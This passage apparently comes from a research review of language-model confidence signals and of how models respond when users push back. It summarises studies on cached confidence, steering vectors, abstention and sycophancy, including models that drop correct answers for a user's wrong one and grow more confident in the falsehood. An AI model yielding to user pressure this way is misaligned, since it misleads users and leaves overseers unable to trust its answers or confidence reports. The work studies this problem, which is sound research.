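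Two further tests checked that the line break holds information about confidence and isn't just a position where the rating is easily disturbed. In the first, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which lowered the rating to the lowest phrase. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone, at layer 25, recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's recovered none. In the second, they moved the line-break state from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised the rating, and swaps between questions with similar ratings had much less effect.

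They also cut particular attention links. Cutting attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control cut did, so the model doesn't seem to compute the rating from scratch at the colon. With a shorter prompt, cutting attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%.

But caching is probably not the whole mechanism. With the ten-phrase prompt, blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the line break could attend to it, 40% still changed, so other tokens must also carry information from the answer. Most of these tokens belong to the confidence instructions, so some of the assessment may happen after the model is asked for its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe caching as the dominant route in the settings they tested, but not the only one.

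The main pattern also appeared with a 0–100 scale, with maths and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. Results were mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Swapping line-break states changed its ratings, but replacing them with an average had no effect, possibly because the reasoning text contained the same information. The researchers did not test whether an instruction to respond "uncertainly" changes the cached assessment or only how the model reports it. A user's objection could also change either the assessment or the report.

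### A richer signal, but not a more accurate one

In Gemma 3 27B, stated confidence mostly doesn't rise and fall with token probabilities, which is evidence that it isn't a readout of them. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their mean, minimum and variance. Together, these explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%.

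The researchers conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. The evidence supports "richer" in the sense that stated confidence draws on more than the answer's log-probability, but this did not make it a better guide to correctness. On the same trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the answer's mean log-probability.

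Stated confidence also varies without any pressure. When the model rated the same answers under two arrangements of the prompt, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63. This is another reason to include a control turn like Tran's when comparing ratings before and after a challenge.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the point at which stated confidence and accuracy diverge. They tested three small open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) with three prompts. One asked the model to solve a problem, another asked it to rate its chance of success without attempting the problem, and the third asked for both.

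One probe for Qwen2.5-7B was trained to predict how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. Both worked on new questions. The accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 when they are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the accuracy and confidence directions, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

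A cosine near zero is weak evidence by itself, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore extracted ten directions for each property and checked whether removing one set damaged predictions of the other. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The two properties are largely but not wholly separate in this model, since the best-matched combinations of directions had a correlation of up to 0.40.

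They then compared the directions under different prompts, this time computing each direction from the difference between average hidden states instead of from probe weights. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21. When the prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem together, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15, so the direction associated with higher stated confidence tended to point away from the one associated with higher accuracy.

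Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of competence. That explanation is doubtful, because their combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they recorded the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The reversal they measured therefore can't come from written reasoning, though the instruction to solve the problem may have changed how the model prepared its reply. They also show this result for only one model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no chat training.

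### Steering the number

Steering a model along the confidence direction changes the confidence it states. To find a direction for steering, Miao and Ungar asked the same questions with eleven framings. One told the model that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities, while another added no note. They chose the framings to produce ratings from about 10–20% up to 95–100%, then compared high and low ratings of the same question. The framings contained no information about the particular problem, so general remarks about caution or ability can change stated confidence a lot.

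Steering Llama-3.1-8B with the resulting vector moved its average stated confidence on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 45.3% down to 18.2% or up to 85.8%, depending on the vector's sign. The effect was much smaller in some cases, and Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence moved only between 52.6% and 64.1% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Vectors derived from MATH also shifted stated confidence on other question sets, and vectors from base models shifted it in their chat versions.

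A single steering strength can't calibrate every question, so the researchers built a two-stage method. First, the accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of solving the problem. Then the method looks up the steering strength at which the model's average stated confidence matches that estimate, and applies it while the model states its confidence. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence on MATH averaged 66.0%. It averaged 35.7% at a strength of −0.50 and 29.3% at −0.75, so if the probe estimated a 30% chance of solving a problem, the method would choose a strength of about −0.7.

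| Model, on MATH | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, although their figures cover a wider range. They conclude that poor calibration is a failure to read out information that the model already has, but their results show only that researchers with a set of labelled answers can recover that information. The probe supplies the well-calibrated figure, and steering makes the model print it. They don't report a comparison with the probe's own estimate, which would show whether steering adds anything.

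The method also predicts success on a question before the model answers. It does not rate particular answers, so it can't be used to compare "Neptune" and "Uranus" after a user has argued for one of them. Trained calibrators for conversations with pushback address that problem.

### Acting on confidence

A confidence signal might predict behaviour without influencing it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this by giving models the option not to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, which provided a calibrated token probability for each answer. It then saw the same questions with a fifth option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

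The first-round token probability predicted whether a model would answer or abstain far better than the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to do either when that probability was about 77%, and each rise of 10 percentage points made abstention about 12 points less likely. Adding stated confidence improved the predictions for all four models tested, even though it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

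To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule linking confidence to abstention.

The swing is large, but the interpretation is partly circular. The researchers built the steering vector by contrasting cases where the model strongly preferred an answer to the abstention option with cases where it barely did. Adding this vector should reduce abstention whether or not it represents confidence. They also measured the "shift in confidence" from the probabilities of the answer and abstention options, which also determine the model's choice. A stricter test would take the vector from a setting where abstention was not an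 option.

### Commitment or correctness?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) includes a test of that kind as part of a larger comparison. Kumaran also led the caching and abstention studies, so much of the evidence on this subject comes from one group using similar prompts.

In the first phase, a model answers a question. In a separate call, it receives the question and its answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The prompt for this call does not mention abstention. In the second phase, the model receives the same question and answer in another call and must either commit, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain. Each confidence signal can then be used to predict whether the answer was correct and whether the model committed to it.

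Kumaran compares the two with the decision-truth gap:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that a randomly chosen answer the model commits to has higher confidence than a randomly chosen answer it withholds. In a hypothetical example, a model gives four answers with stated confidences of 95, 90, 70 and 60. It commits to the first two and withholds the others, and the first and third are correct. Both committed answers have higher confidence than both withheld ones, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The correct answer has higher confidence than the wrong one in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.75 and the gap is +0.25.

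Four models answered without written reasoning. They took a four-option version of SimpleQA and a set of science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, and rated their answers with ten phrases and, separately, with a number from 0 to 100. These are the gaps:

| Questions | Model | Phrases | 0–100 | Calibrated token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
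| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's confidence phrases predicted abstention much better than correctness, with an AUROC of about 0.80 for abstention and 0.53, barely better than guessing, for correctness. Its token probability predicted correctness slightly better than abstention (0.66 versus 0.64).

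Several results don't separate the signals cleanly. On SimpleQA, the token probabilities of Gemma 3 and GPT-4o also predicted abstention clearly better than correctness. The abstention prompt may explain part of this gap, since it urged the models to be careful. When Kumaran removed that warning, the gap for token probabilities fell to +0.02 in GPT-4o but was still +0.09 in Gemma 3. The gaps for stated confidence were mostly unaffected.

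The two negative gaps for numerical ratings, both on MMLU-Pro, come from poor data. Gemma 3 gave a usable number for only 307 of 500 questions. Gemma 4 gave one for 296, and 292 of those were exactly 100. A rating that almost never varies can't predict anything, so Gemma 4's gap isn't evidence against the commitment account.

Kumaran then tested four models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode. The tests added two harder question sets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, to the original two. Stated confidence had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.08. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gaps on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro were about +0.05 and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

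Token probability lost its advantage in the reasoning models. Stated confidence was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in four of the seven combinations where token probability was available. By the end of a long chain of reasoning, the model has usually settled on an answer, so the probability of the final token reflects little of its earlier doubts. The finding that token probability is the better guide to correctness therefore applies to models that answer multiple-choice questions directly.

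### Can a threshold explain the gap?

The gap can be positive even if stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly, no matter how well it predicts correctness. The four invented answers above fit this rule, with a threshold of 80.

Kumaran tries to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can explain. For each model and question set without written reasoning, Kumaran fits a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, then keeps the remainder. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise and predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also contains a commitment component, the remainder should predict abstention but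 not correctness.

The results matched the second description. With the phrase ratings, the part of stated confidence that remained after removing token probability predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. The reverse analysis removed stated confidence from token probability, and what remained predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

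This test is less decisive than it looks, because its first prediction holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. Suppose two answers have the same token probability, and noise raises the model's confidence to 85 in one and lowers it to 75 in the other. With a threshold of 80, the model commits to the first and withholds the second. The remainder then predicts the decision even though it is only noise. A noisy estimate of correctness that also controls the decision would therefore produce the pattern that Kumaran attributes to a separate commitment component.

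The models without written reasoning gave their ratings and made their decisions in separate calls, always choosing the most likely token, so random sampling can't have moved both together. Something stable in how the model processes a particular question and answer must influence both. It could be a readiness to commit, or an ordinary but poorly informed estimate of correctness that the model acts on. Kumaran allows that stated confidence may still count as confidence on either reading. Either way, an overseer can learn more from the rating about what the model will do than about whether it is right.

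### The state just after the answer

Evidence from hidden states supports a link between the cached assessment and the later decision. Kumaran trained probes on Gemma 4's hidden state immediately after the answer, before any mention of abstention. A probe for the later decision reached an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. The directions for decision and correctness were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.01. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

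Some of this difference is expected. The model itself produces the decision, but correctness depends on facts the model may not have, and a probe can't recover facts from a hidden state if the model never learned them.

The steering test avoids the main weakness of the earlier abstention experiment. Kumaran built one vector from states with high and low stated confidence and another from states with high and low token probability. Both used the hidden state after the answer, in a prompt with no option to abstain. Kumaran then removed from each vector what it shared with the other and added the result when Gemma 4 decided whether to commit to an answer. Steering towards low stated confidence increased abstention, while steering towards high stated confidence reduced it only slightly, probably because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

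The vector specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision responds to both signals. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two original vectors were too similar to separate cleanly (cosine similarity of about 0.80). Given that overlap, stated confidence and token probability may not have separate internal sources in every model.

### What this predicts about pushback

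None of these experiments included a user who disagreed with the model, so their implications for pushback are inferences, not findings.

Suppose again that a model answers "Neptune" and the user replies, "I think that's wrong, it's Uranus." The objection can't change the hidden states right after "Neptune", because earlier tokens never draw on later ones. Any cached assessment of the first answer therefore stays the same. But if someone now asks the model to rate "Neptune", it can draw on both that assessment and the user's objection. If the request repeats the answer, the model may also form a new assessment with the objection in its context. The new rating could fall sharply even though the original assessment hasn't changed.

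If the commitment account is right, stated confidence in "Neptune" should fall most when the model is about to change its answer, whether or not "Neptune" is correct. After a flip to "Uranus", stated confidence in "Uranus" should be fairly high, because the model is now prepared to give that answer. Low stated confidence would therefore predict a coming flip better than it would predict an error.

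Answer probability may also lose its closer link to correctness under pressure from a user. In Kumaran's experiments, no user had argued for or against an answer before the model gave it. Sequence likelihood becomes worse at separating right from wrong answers after persuasion. Hidden states might retain information about accuracy for longer, if pressure mainly moves them along the direction for stated confidence. Miao and Ungar's results are consistent with this, but they cover only small models and questions that nobody had disputed.

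The commitment account would not extend to conversations with pushback if stated confidence after a challenge separated right answers from wrong ones better than it predicted whether the model would change its answer.

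## Which part of a user's message moves which signal

If a model's confidence changes after a user writes "I think that's wrong, it's Uranus", the cause could be the dispute, the supplied answer or the extra turn. Tran separated these possibilities by keeping the first turn of each conversation fixed and varying only the user's second message. Tran measured stated confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and a hidden-state probe on the same conversations, so different questions or different pressure can't explain differences between the signals.

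### What the user does and what answer the user supplies

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 200 TriviaQA questions, always choosing the most likely next token, and got 119 right. In the second message, the user asked again, agreed, disputed the answer or just stated one. Some disputes also supplied an answer, either the correct one or a plausible wrong one. In the table, "repaired" means that an answer went from wrong to right, and "broken" means the reverse.

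| Second message | Repaired (of 81) | Broken (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to change only if sure | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Asks again ("Again, briefly.") | 4 | 12 | 55.5% |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Agrees and repeats the model's answer | 0 | 2 | 58.5% |
| Empty challenge | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Challenge with the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
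| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Challenge with a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

The answer supplied by the user largely determined the model's next answer. The model corrected 57 errors when the user simply stated the right answer, and only 65 when the user also challenged it. A challenge that supplied no answer led the model to correct 12 errors and change 71 correct answers to wrong ones, an effect Tran compares to added randomness.

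Tran concludes that the user's action alone almost never changes an answer. This is true of asking again and agreeing, but not of disputing, since the empty challenge changed 60% of the correct answers. Disputing an answer rarely leads the model to the right one.

Some correct answers appear to become incorrect even when the user supplies the right answer. At least 80% of these cases are scoring errors, in which the first answer was already an acceptable form of the right one. A plainly stated wrong answer turned 77 correct answers incorrect, while a challenge containing a wrong answer did so for only 30. This difference is harder to explain, but the accusation in the challenge may have made the model more resistant, or the challenge templates may have differed from the plain statement in some other way.

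Wording affects how often a model gives way. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, compared twelve independently written pressure messages with a standard contradiction. On average, models adopted the false answer less often after the twelve messages, by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B and 29 points for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Tran's main contrast, between messages that name the right answer and messages that give no answer, is more reliable than any single rate. Across 27 everyday paraphrases, messages naming the right answer repaired 27.5% of all items on average, compared with 2.6% for messages without an answer.

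The contrast also appeared in other open-weight models and on other question sets. In twelve selected combinations of model and question set, a challenge with the right answer repaired 48 to 116 of 200 items, while asking again repaired 0 to 11. Some models accepted wrong answers less readily than others. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, it mattered whether the supplied answer was right. It took up the right answer on 50 TriviaQA questions, but a challenge with a wrong answer broke only 8 of its correct answers.

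Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, provide a larger check using multiple-choice questions. They took 1,000 exam questions that all 49 of their models and training checkpoints answered correctly, then challenged each answer with eleven messages that named no alternative and six that named a wrong option. Naming an option broke more answers in every model, including these five:

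| Model | Broken, no alternative named | Broken, wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |

The gap is much wider here than in Tran's experiment, where an empty challenge turned nearly as many correct answers wrong as a plainly stated wrong answer did. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Blank and colleagues' models had to answer easy questions with a single letter, whereas Tran's model could replace a correct short answer with anything.

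Larger commercial models also follow supplied answers, especially when the prompt gives some reason to believe them. Shapira and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models with prompts in which the user backed one wrong option and an outside source backed another. When the models changed their answer, they usually sided with whichever party the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin. Every message in the study supplied an answer, so it doesn't show how these models react to a challenge without one.

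### Four signals from the same conversations

Tran measured how each signal changed between the first and second answers. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-7B on the 200 TriviaQA questions, with the change in accuracy for comparison:

| Second message | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.025 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
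| Agrees | −0.030 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Challenge with a wrong answer | −0.150 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Challenge with the right answer | +0.250 | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

In every row, some signals rise while others fall. Stated confidence falls even when the user agrees with the model, and it falls by 0.15 after corrections that raise accuracy by 25 percentage points. Tran argues that signals that respond so differently can't all be estimates of a single underlying confidence.

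The signals disagree less after subtracting the effect of an extra turn. Subtracting the "asks again" row from the wrong-answer row leaves changes of −0.07 for stated confidence, −0.12 for likelihood, −0.18 for the probe and −0.265 for P(True). All four signals fall when the user argues for a wrong answer, compared with a second turn that adds no pressure. The same subtraction for corrections leaves changes of no more than 0.05 in either direction. Much of the disagreement in the table comes from the model repeating itself, which raises likelihood and the probe score but lowers stated confidence.

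An overseer who looks only at the raw second-turn change would still get contradictory readings. The averages also hide large differences between questions:

| Second message and outcome | P(True) | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, answer stays wrong | +0.012 | +0.38 |
| Challenge with a wrong answer, answer stays wrong | −0.171 | +0.27 |
| Challenge with a wrong answer, right answer breaks | −0.845 | −0.35 |
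| Challenge with the right answer, wrong answer repaired | +0.148 | +0.64 |

P(True) fell by 0.845 for the 30 broken answers, which make up 15% of the questions but account for about half of the average fall in P(True). If P(True) rates the answer given at each turn, as the likelihood and probe scores do, the model adopted the user's wrong answer and then gave it a very low probability of being true, so in these cases its true-or-false verdict was more accurate than its reply.

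The fall in stated confidence only partly fits the commitment account, which predicts the largest falls just before a flip. Stated confidence also fell by 0.10 when the user asked again, even though almost no answers changed, so more than half of the fall under wrong persuasion could be due to the extra turn alone. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) compared informative hints with placebo hints and found that extra turns alone can also raise stated confidence.

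### Calibration and ranking after wrong persuasion

Tran also tested how well each signal predicted correctness before and after the challenge with a wrong answer. The test covers the 195 questions where the stated confidence was readable at both turns, and it scores each signal at each turn against whether that turn's answer was correct.

| Signal | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
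|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe, on held-out questions | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |

Before the challenge, likelihood, the probe and P(True) were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. After it, P(True) was as good as before, while the other two had lost most of their advantage over guessing. An overseer could not have predicted from the first-turn scores which signal would remain reliable.

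The ECE of likelihood rose mostly because accuracy fell. Average likelihood rose by 0.02 and accuracy fell by 0.15, a combined 0.17 that nearly matches the 0.18 rise in ECE. The fall in AUROC is a separate problem that temperature scaling could not fix, because wrong answers now often had a higher likelihood than right ones.

The model was badly underconfident at both turns. Its stated confidence averaged 0.28 at the first turn, when 59% of its answers were right, and 0.10 at the second, when 44% were right. The gap between the averages therefore grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34. The ECE of stated confidence still fell from 0.497 to 0.375, but that drop does not mean the model became less underconfident.

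ECE can fall without confidence reports becoming more useful. For example, a model that reports 0% confidence in every answer has an ECE equal to its accuracy. If a user talks it out of enough correct answers to cut its accuracy from 59% to 44%, its ECE improves from 0.59 to 0.44. Similarly, accuracy here fell towards stated confidence that was already too low. The first-turn ECE of 0.497 also exceeds the 0.31 gap between average accuracy and average stated confidence, so some groups of answers must have been overconfident. At the second turn, the ECE was close to that turn's gap, so there can have been little overconfidence.

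Before the challenge, stated confidence was barely better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.564. Afterwards, the AUROC rose to 0.729. Stated confidence may have begun to reflect correctness, or it may have reflected whether the model had just given in to the user, which is closely related to correctness when the user is always wrong. Measuring the AUROC of stated confidence for predicting flips would help separate these explanations.

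The low starting value is also odd. Qwen-2.5-7B's stated confidence averaged 0.28 here on trivia it mostly got right, whereas Karmakar and Chatterjee found that it greatly overstated its confidence on hard exam questions. Tran had the model write its confidence in a separate field of the reply, which may have affected the figures. The row for stated confidence is therefore the least likely to hold under another prompt.

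### How naming an answer changes token probabilities

Likelihood could stop ranking correct answers above wrong ones if a user's wrong answer becomes easy for the model to repeat. Two studies measured this directly by comparing the probabilities of multiple-choice letters with and without a suggested answer.

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, simulated a student asking five OpenAI models about 14,042 exam questions. The student either gave no hint, asked about one option ("Is it C?") or mentioned two. For GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, Arvin also recorded the probability of each letter. On one question whose correct answer is B, the probabilities were:

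| Option | No hint | Student asks about C | Student mentions A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B (correct) | 63.7% | 1% | 0% |
| C | 20.7% | 98.9% | 0% |
| D | 14.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

A tentative question raised the probability of C from 20.7% to almost 100%. Mentioning A had no visible effect, probably because its probability was already close to zero. Across the whole set, an option generally became more probable when the student mentioned it and less probable when the student mentioned others. These changes were much smaller for options that were already nearly certain or nearly impossible according to the model's probabilities. GPT-4.1-nano switched to an option the student had mentioned on 18.8% of questions, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o.

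In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) used stronger pressure. They gave 22 models 1,302 exam questions twice, once as written and once with a false expert claim at the end, such as "As an experienced physician, I am confident that option B is correct." The models replied in a structured format, and the researchers collected the log-probabilities of the four letters at the final-answer field, normalised them and compared them across the two versions.

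| Model | Gave the claimed answer | Accuracy without and with the claim | Change in probability, right option | Change in probability, claimed option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 44%, 4% | −0.33 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 72%, 18% | −0.51 | +0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 62%, 25% | −0.36 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44% | 81%, 50% | −0.17 | +0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 76%, 71% | −0.05 | +0.06 |
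| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 78%, 76% | −0.01 | +0.02 |

GPT-4 gave its wrong answers under pressure from a claim in the prompt an average probability of 94.8%, compared with 86.9% for its correct answers without the claim. Celebi and colleagues describe this as growing certainty in a falsehood. But each figure measures confidence in whichever answer the model gave at the time, and the prompt contained the claimed letter, so part of the rise may come from the model repeating it.

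The average changes in probability also add less information to the flip rates than they seem to. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 54 percentage points and its probability for the right option fell by 0.51, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 37 points and 0.36. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, changing its answer moves nearly all of that probability to another, so the average change in probability is close to the change in accuracy. DeepSeek-chat is an exception, since its accuracy fell by 31 points but its probability fell by only 0.17. Comparisons between models are rough because Celebi and colleagues used different temperatures for different models, ranging from 1 to 5. They report no confidence figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 mini, two of the models that resisted best.

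Neither study included a prompt that mentions an option without suggesting it is right. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, used such a control: "One of the listed options is B." They tested 13 checkpoints of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and measured how far each message reduced the model's lead, which is the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the named one:

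push = lead before the message − lead after it

In Arvin's example, B's lead over C is ln(63.7 / 20.7), or 1.1, before the student asks about C, and ln(1 / 98.9), or −4.6, afterwards, so the push is 5.7. The named option can become the model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead.

On MMLU, the exam questions that Arvin also used, merely mentioning an option raised its probability between half as much and fully as much as attributing it to a professor, and between a third and three-quarters as much as having a user insist on it. A large part of the rise in a named option's probability can therefore occur when nobody has claimed that the option is right. The control isn't perfect, since singling out one of four options could itself hint that it matters, but it gives good reason not to treat the whole rise as a change in an estimate of the truth.

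Arvin, like Celebi and colleagues, put the suggestion in the same message as the question, so their results probably understate the effect of challenging an answer the model has already given. When Yao and colleagues placed "I think the answer is X" alongside the question, models with chat training switched to the wrong option on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came after the model's answer, the range was 61% to 100%.

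A large lead didn't reliably protect the answer in the second turn either. When the challenge named an alternative, the OLMo-2 models with chat training gave up all of the answers in the top fifth by lead, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave up only about a quarter. An empty challenge had less effect, with models giving up 6% to 52% of these answers. High answer probability before a challenge therefore gives some protection against an empty challenge but, in most of these models, little against a named alternative.

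### What the frozen probe follows

On the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both the first time and when the user asked again, the score from Tran's frozen probe rose by an average of 0.38. It rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions in this group.

On 67 of the 81 questions, the model repeated exactly the same wrong answer, yet the average score rose by about 0.40. A measure of truth should not rise when the answer is still wrong. Since the answer had not changed, the rise must have come from the surrounding conversation. The score also rose when the model adopted the right answer and fell when it abandoned a right answer. Tran calls the score a "persistence readout", meaning that it tends to track the answer the model keeps, but does not claim that the score causes the model to keep it.

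Part of this rise may be an artefact of how the probe was trained. Tran computed these scores on the same questions used to fit the probe, which separated right from wrong first answers perfectly on those questions (AUROC 1.000). Wrong first answers therefore started with scores near zero, and almost any change in their hidden states would have raised the scores. This could help explain why scores on persistent errors rose in all 24 combinations of model and question set that Tran examined.

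Testing the probe on questions it has never seen avoids this problem. Tran split the questions into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. The average changes on persistent errors were:

| Model | User asks again | User agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.321 | +0.324 |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.201 | +0.119 |
| Qwen2-7B | +0.067 | +0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.100 | +0.117 |
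| Mistral-7B | negative | negative |
| Phi-4 | negative | negative |

The rise remains for Qwen2.5-7B and, to a lesser extent, Llama-3-8B, but for Qwen2-7B it is too small to distinguish from zero. The probes for all six models could rank first answers on unseen questions, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.85, so poor probes alone don't explain the failures. The evidence that such a probe follows persistence is good for one model and moderate for another. More evidence supports the broader warning that a probe can rank first answers well and still give misleading scores after the user replies.

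### Failed predictions and other models

Before generating any data, Tran registered two hypotheses about wrong persuasion. The first was that the frozen probe would predict the correctness of the second answer better than stated confidence would, but its advantage was only 0.06, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The second was that stated confidence would rise while the probe's estimate would not, but stated confidence fell by 0.17. Tran reports both failures and labels the findings about the four signals as exploratory. Tran chose what to compare after seeing the data, so those findings need independent replication more than a confirmed prediction would.

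Stated confidence fell on all six Qwen2.5-7B question sets and under all four main messages, a pattern no other model showed. Phi-4's stated confidence rose under all four messages. For the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 14 billion parameters, stated confidence rose slightly when the user agreed. Llama-3's reports clustered at zero, and Tran excluded them as unreliable.

Tran later measured the other signals in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Qwen2-7B. When the user asked again, likelihood rose in every model except Mistral, P(True) stayed within 0.03 of its starting value, and the average probe score fell in three of the four. The signals still diverged, but in a different pattern. The finding that P(True) keeps its ranking ability while likelihood loses it comes from the comparison of ECE and AUROC, which covers only wrong persuasion of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 195 TriviaQA questions.

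### Errors that survive a second try

If no signal reliably identifies errors after a second turn, an overseer probably can't rely on the model to correct itself when given another chance. Tran followed the 81 persistent errors through further turns. Asking again corrected one by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. Starting a fresh chat corrected none, while stating the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

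Two preregistered studies extended the test to more questions and models. Each row gives the share of persistent errors that a third-turn message repaired:

| Model and number of errors | Asks again | Fresh chat | Open prompt, no answer | Right answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (81, original set) | 1% | 0% | 6% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (230) | 3% | 5% | 3% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B (160) | 1% | 0% | 9% | 89% |
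| Mistral-7B (139) | 1% | 0% | 1% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (61) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 92% |

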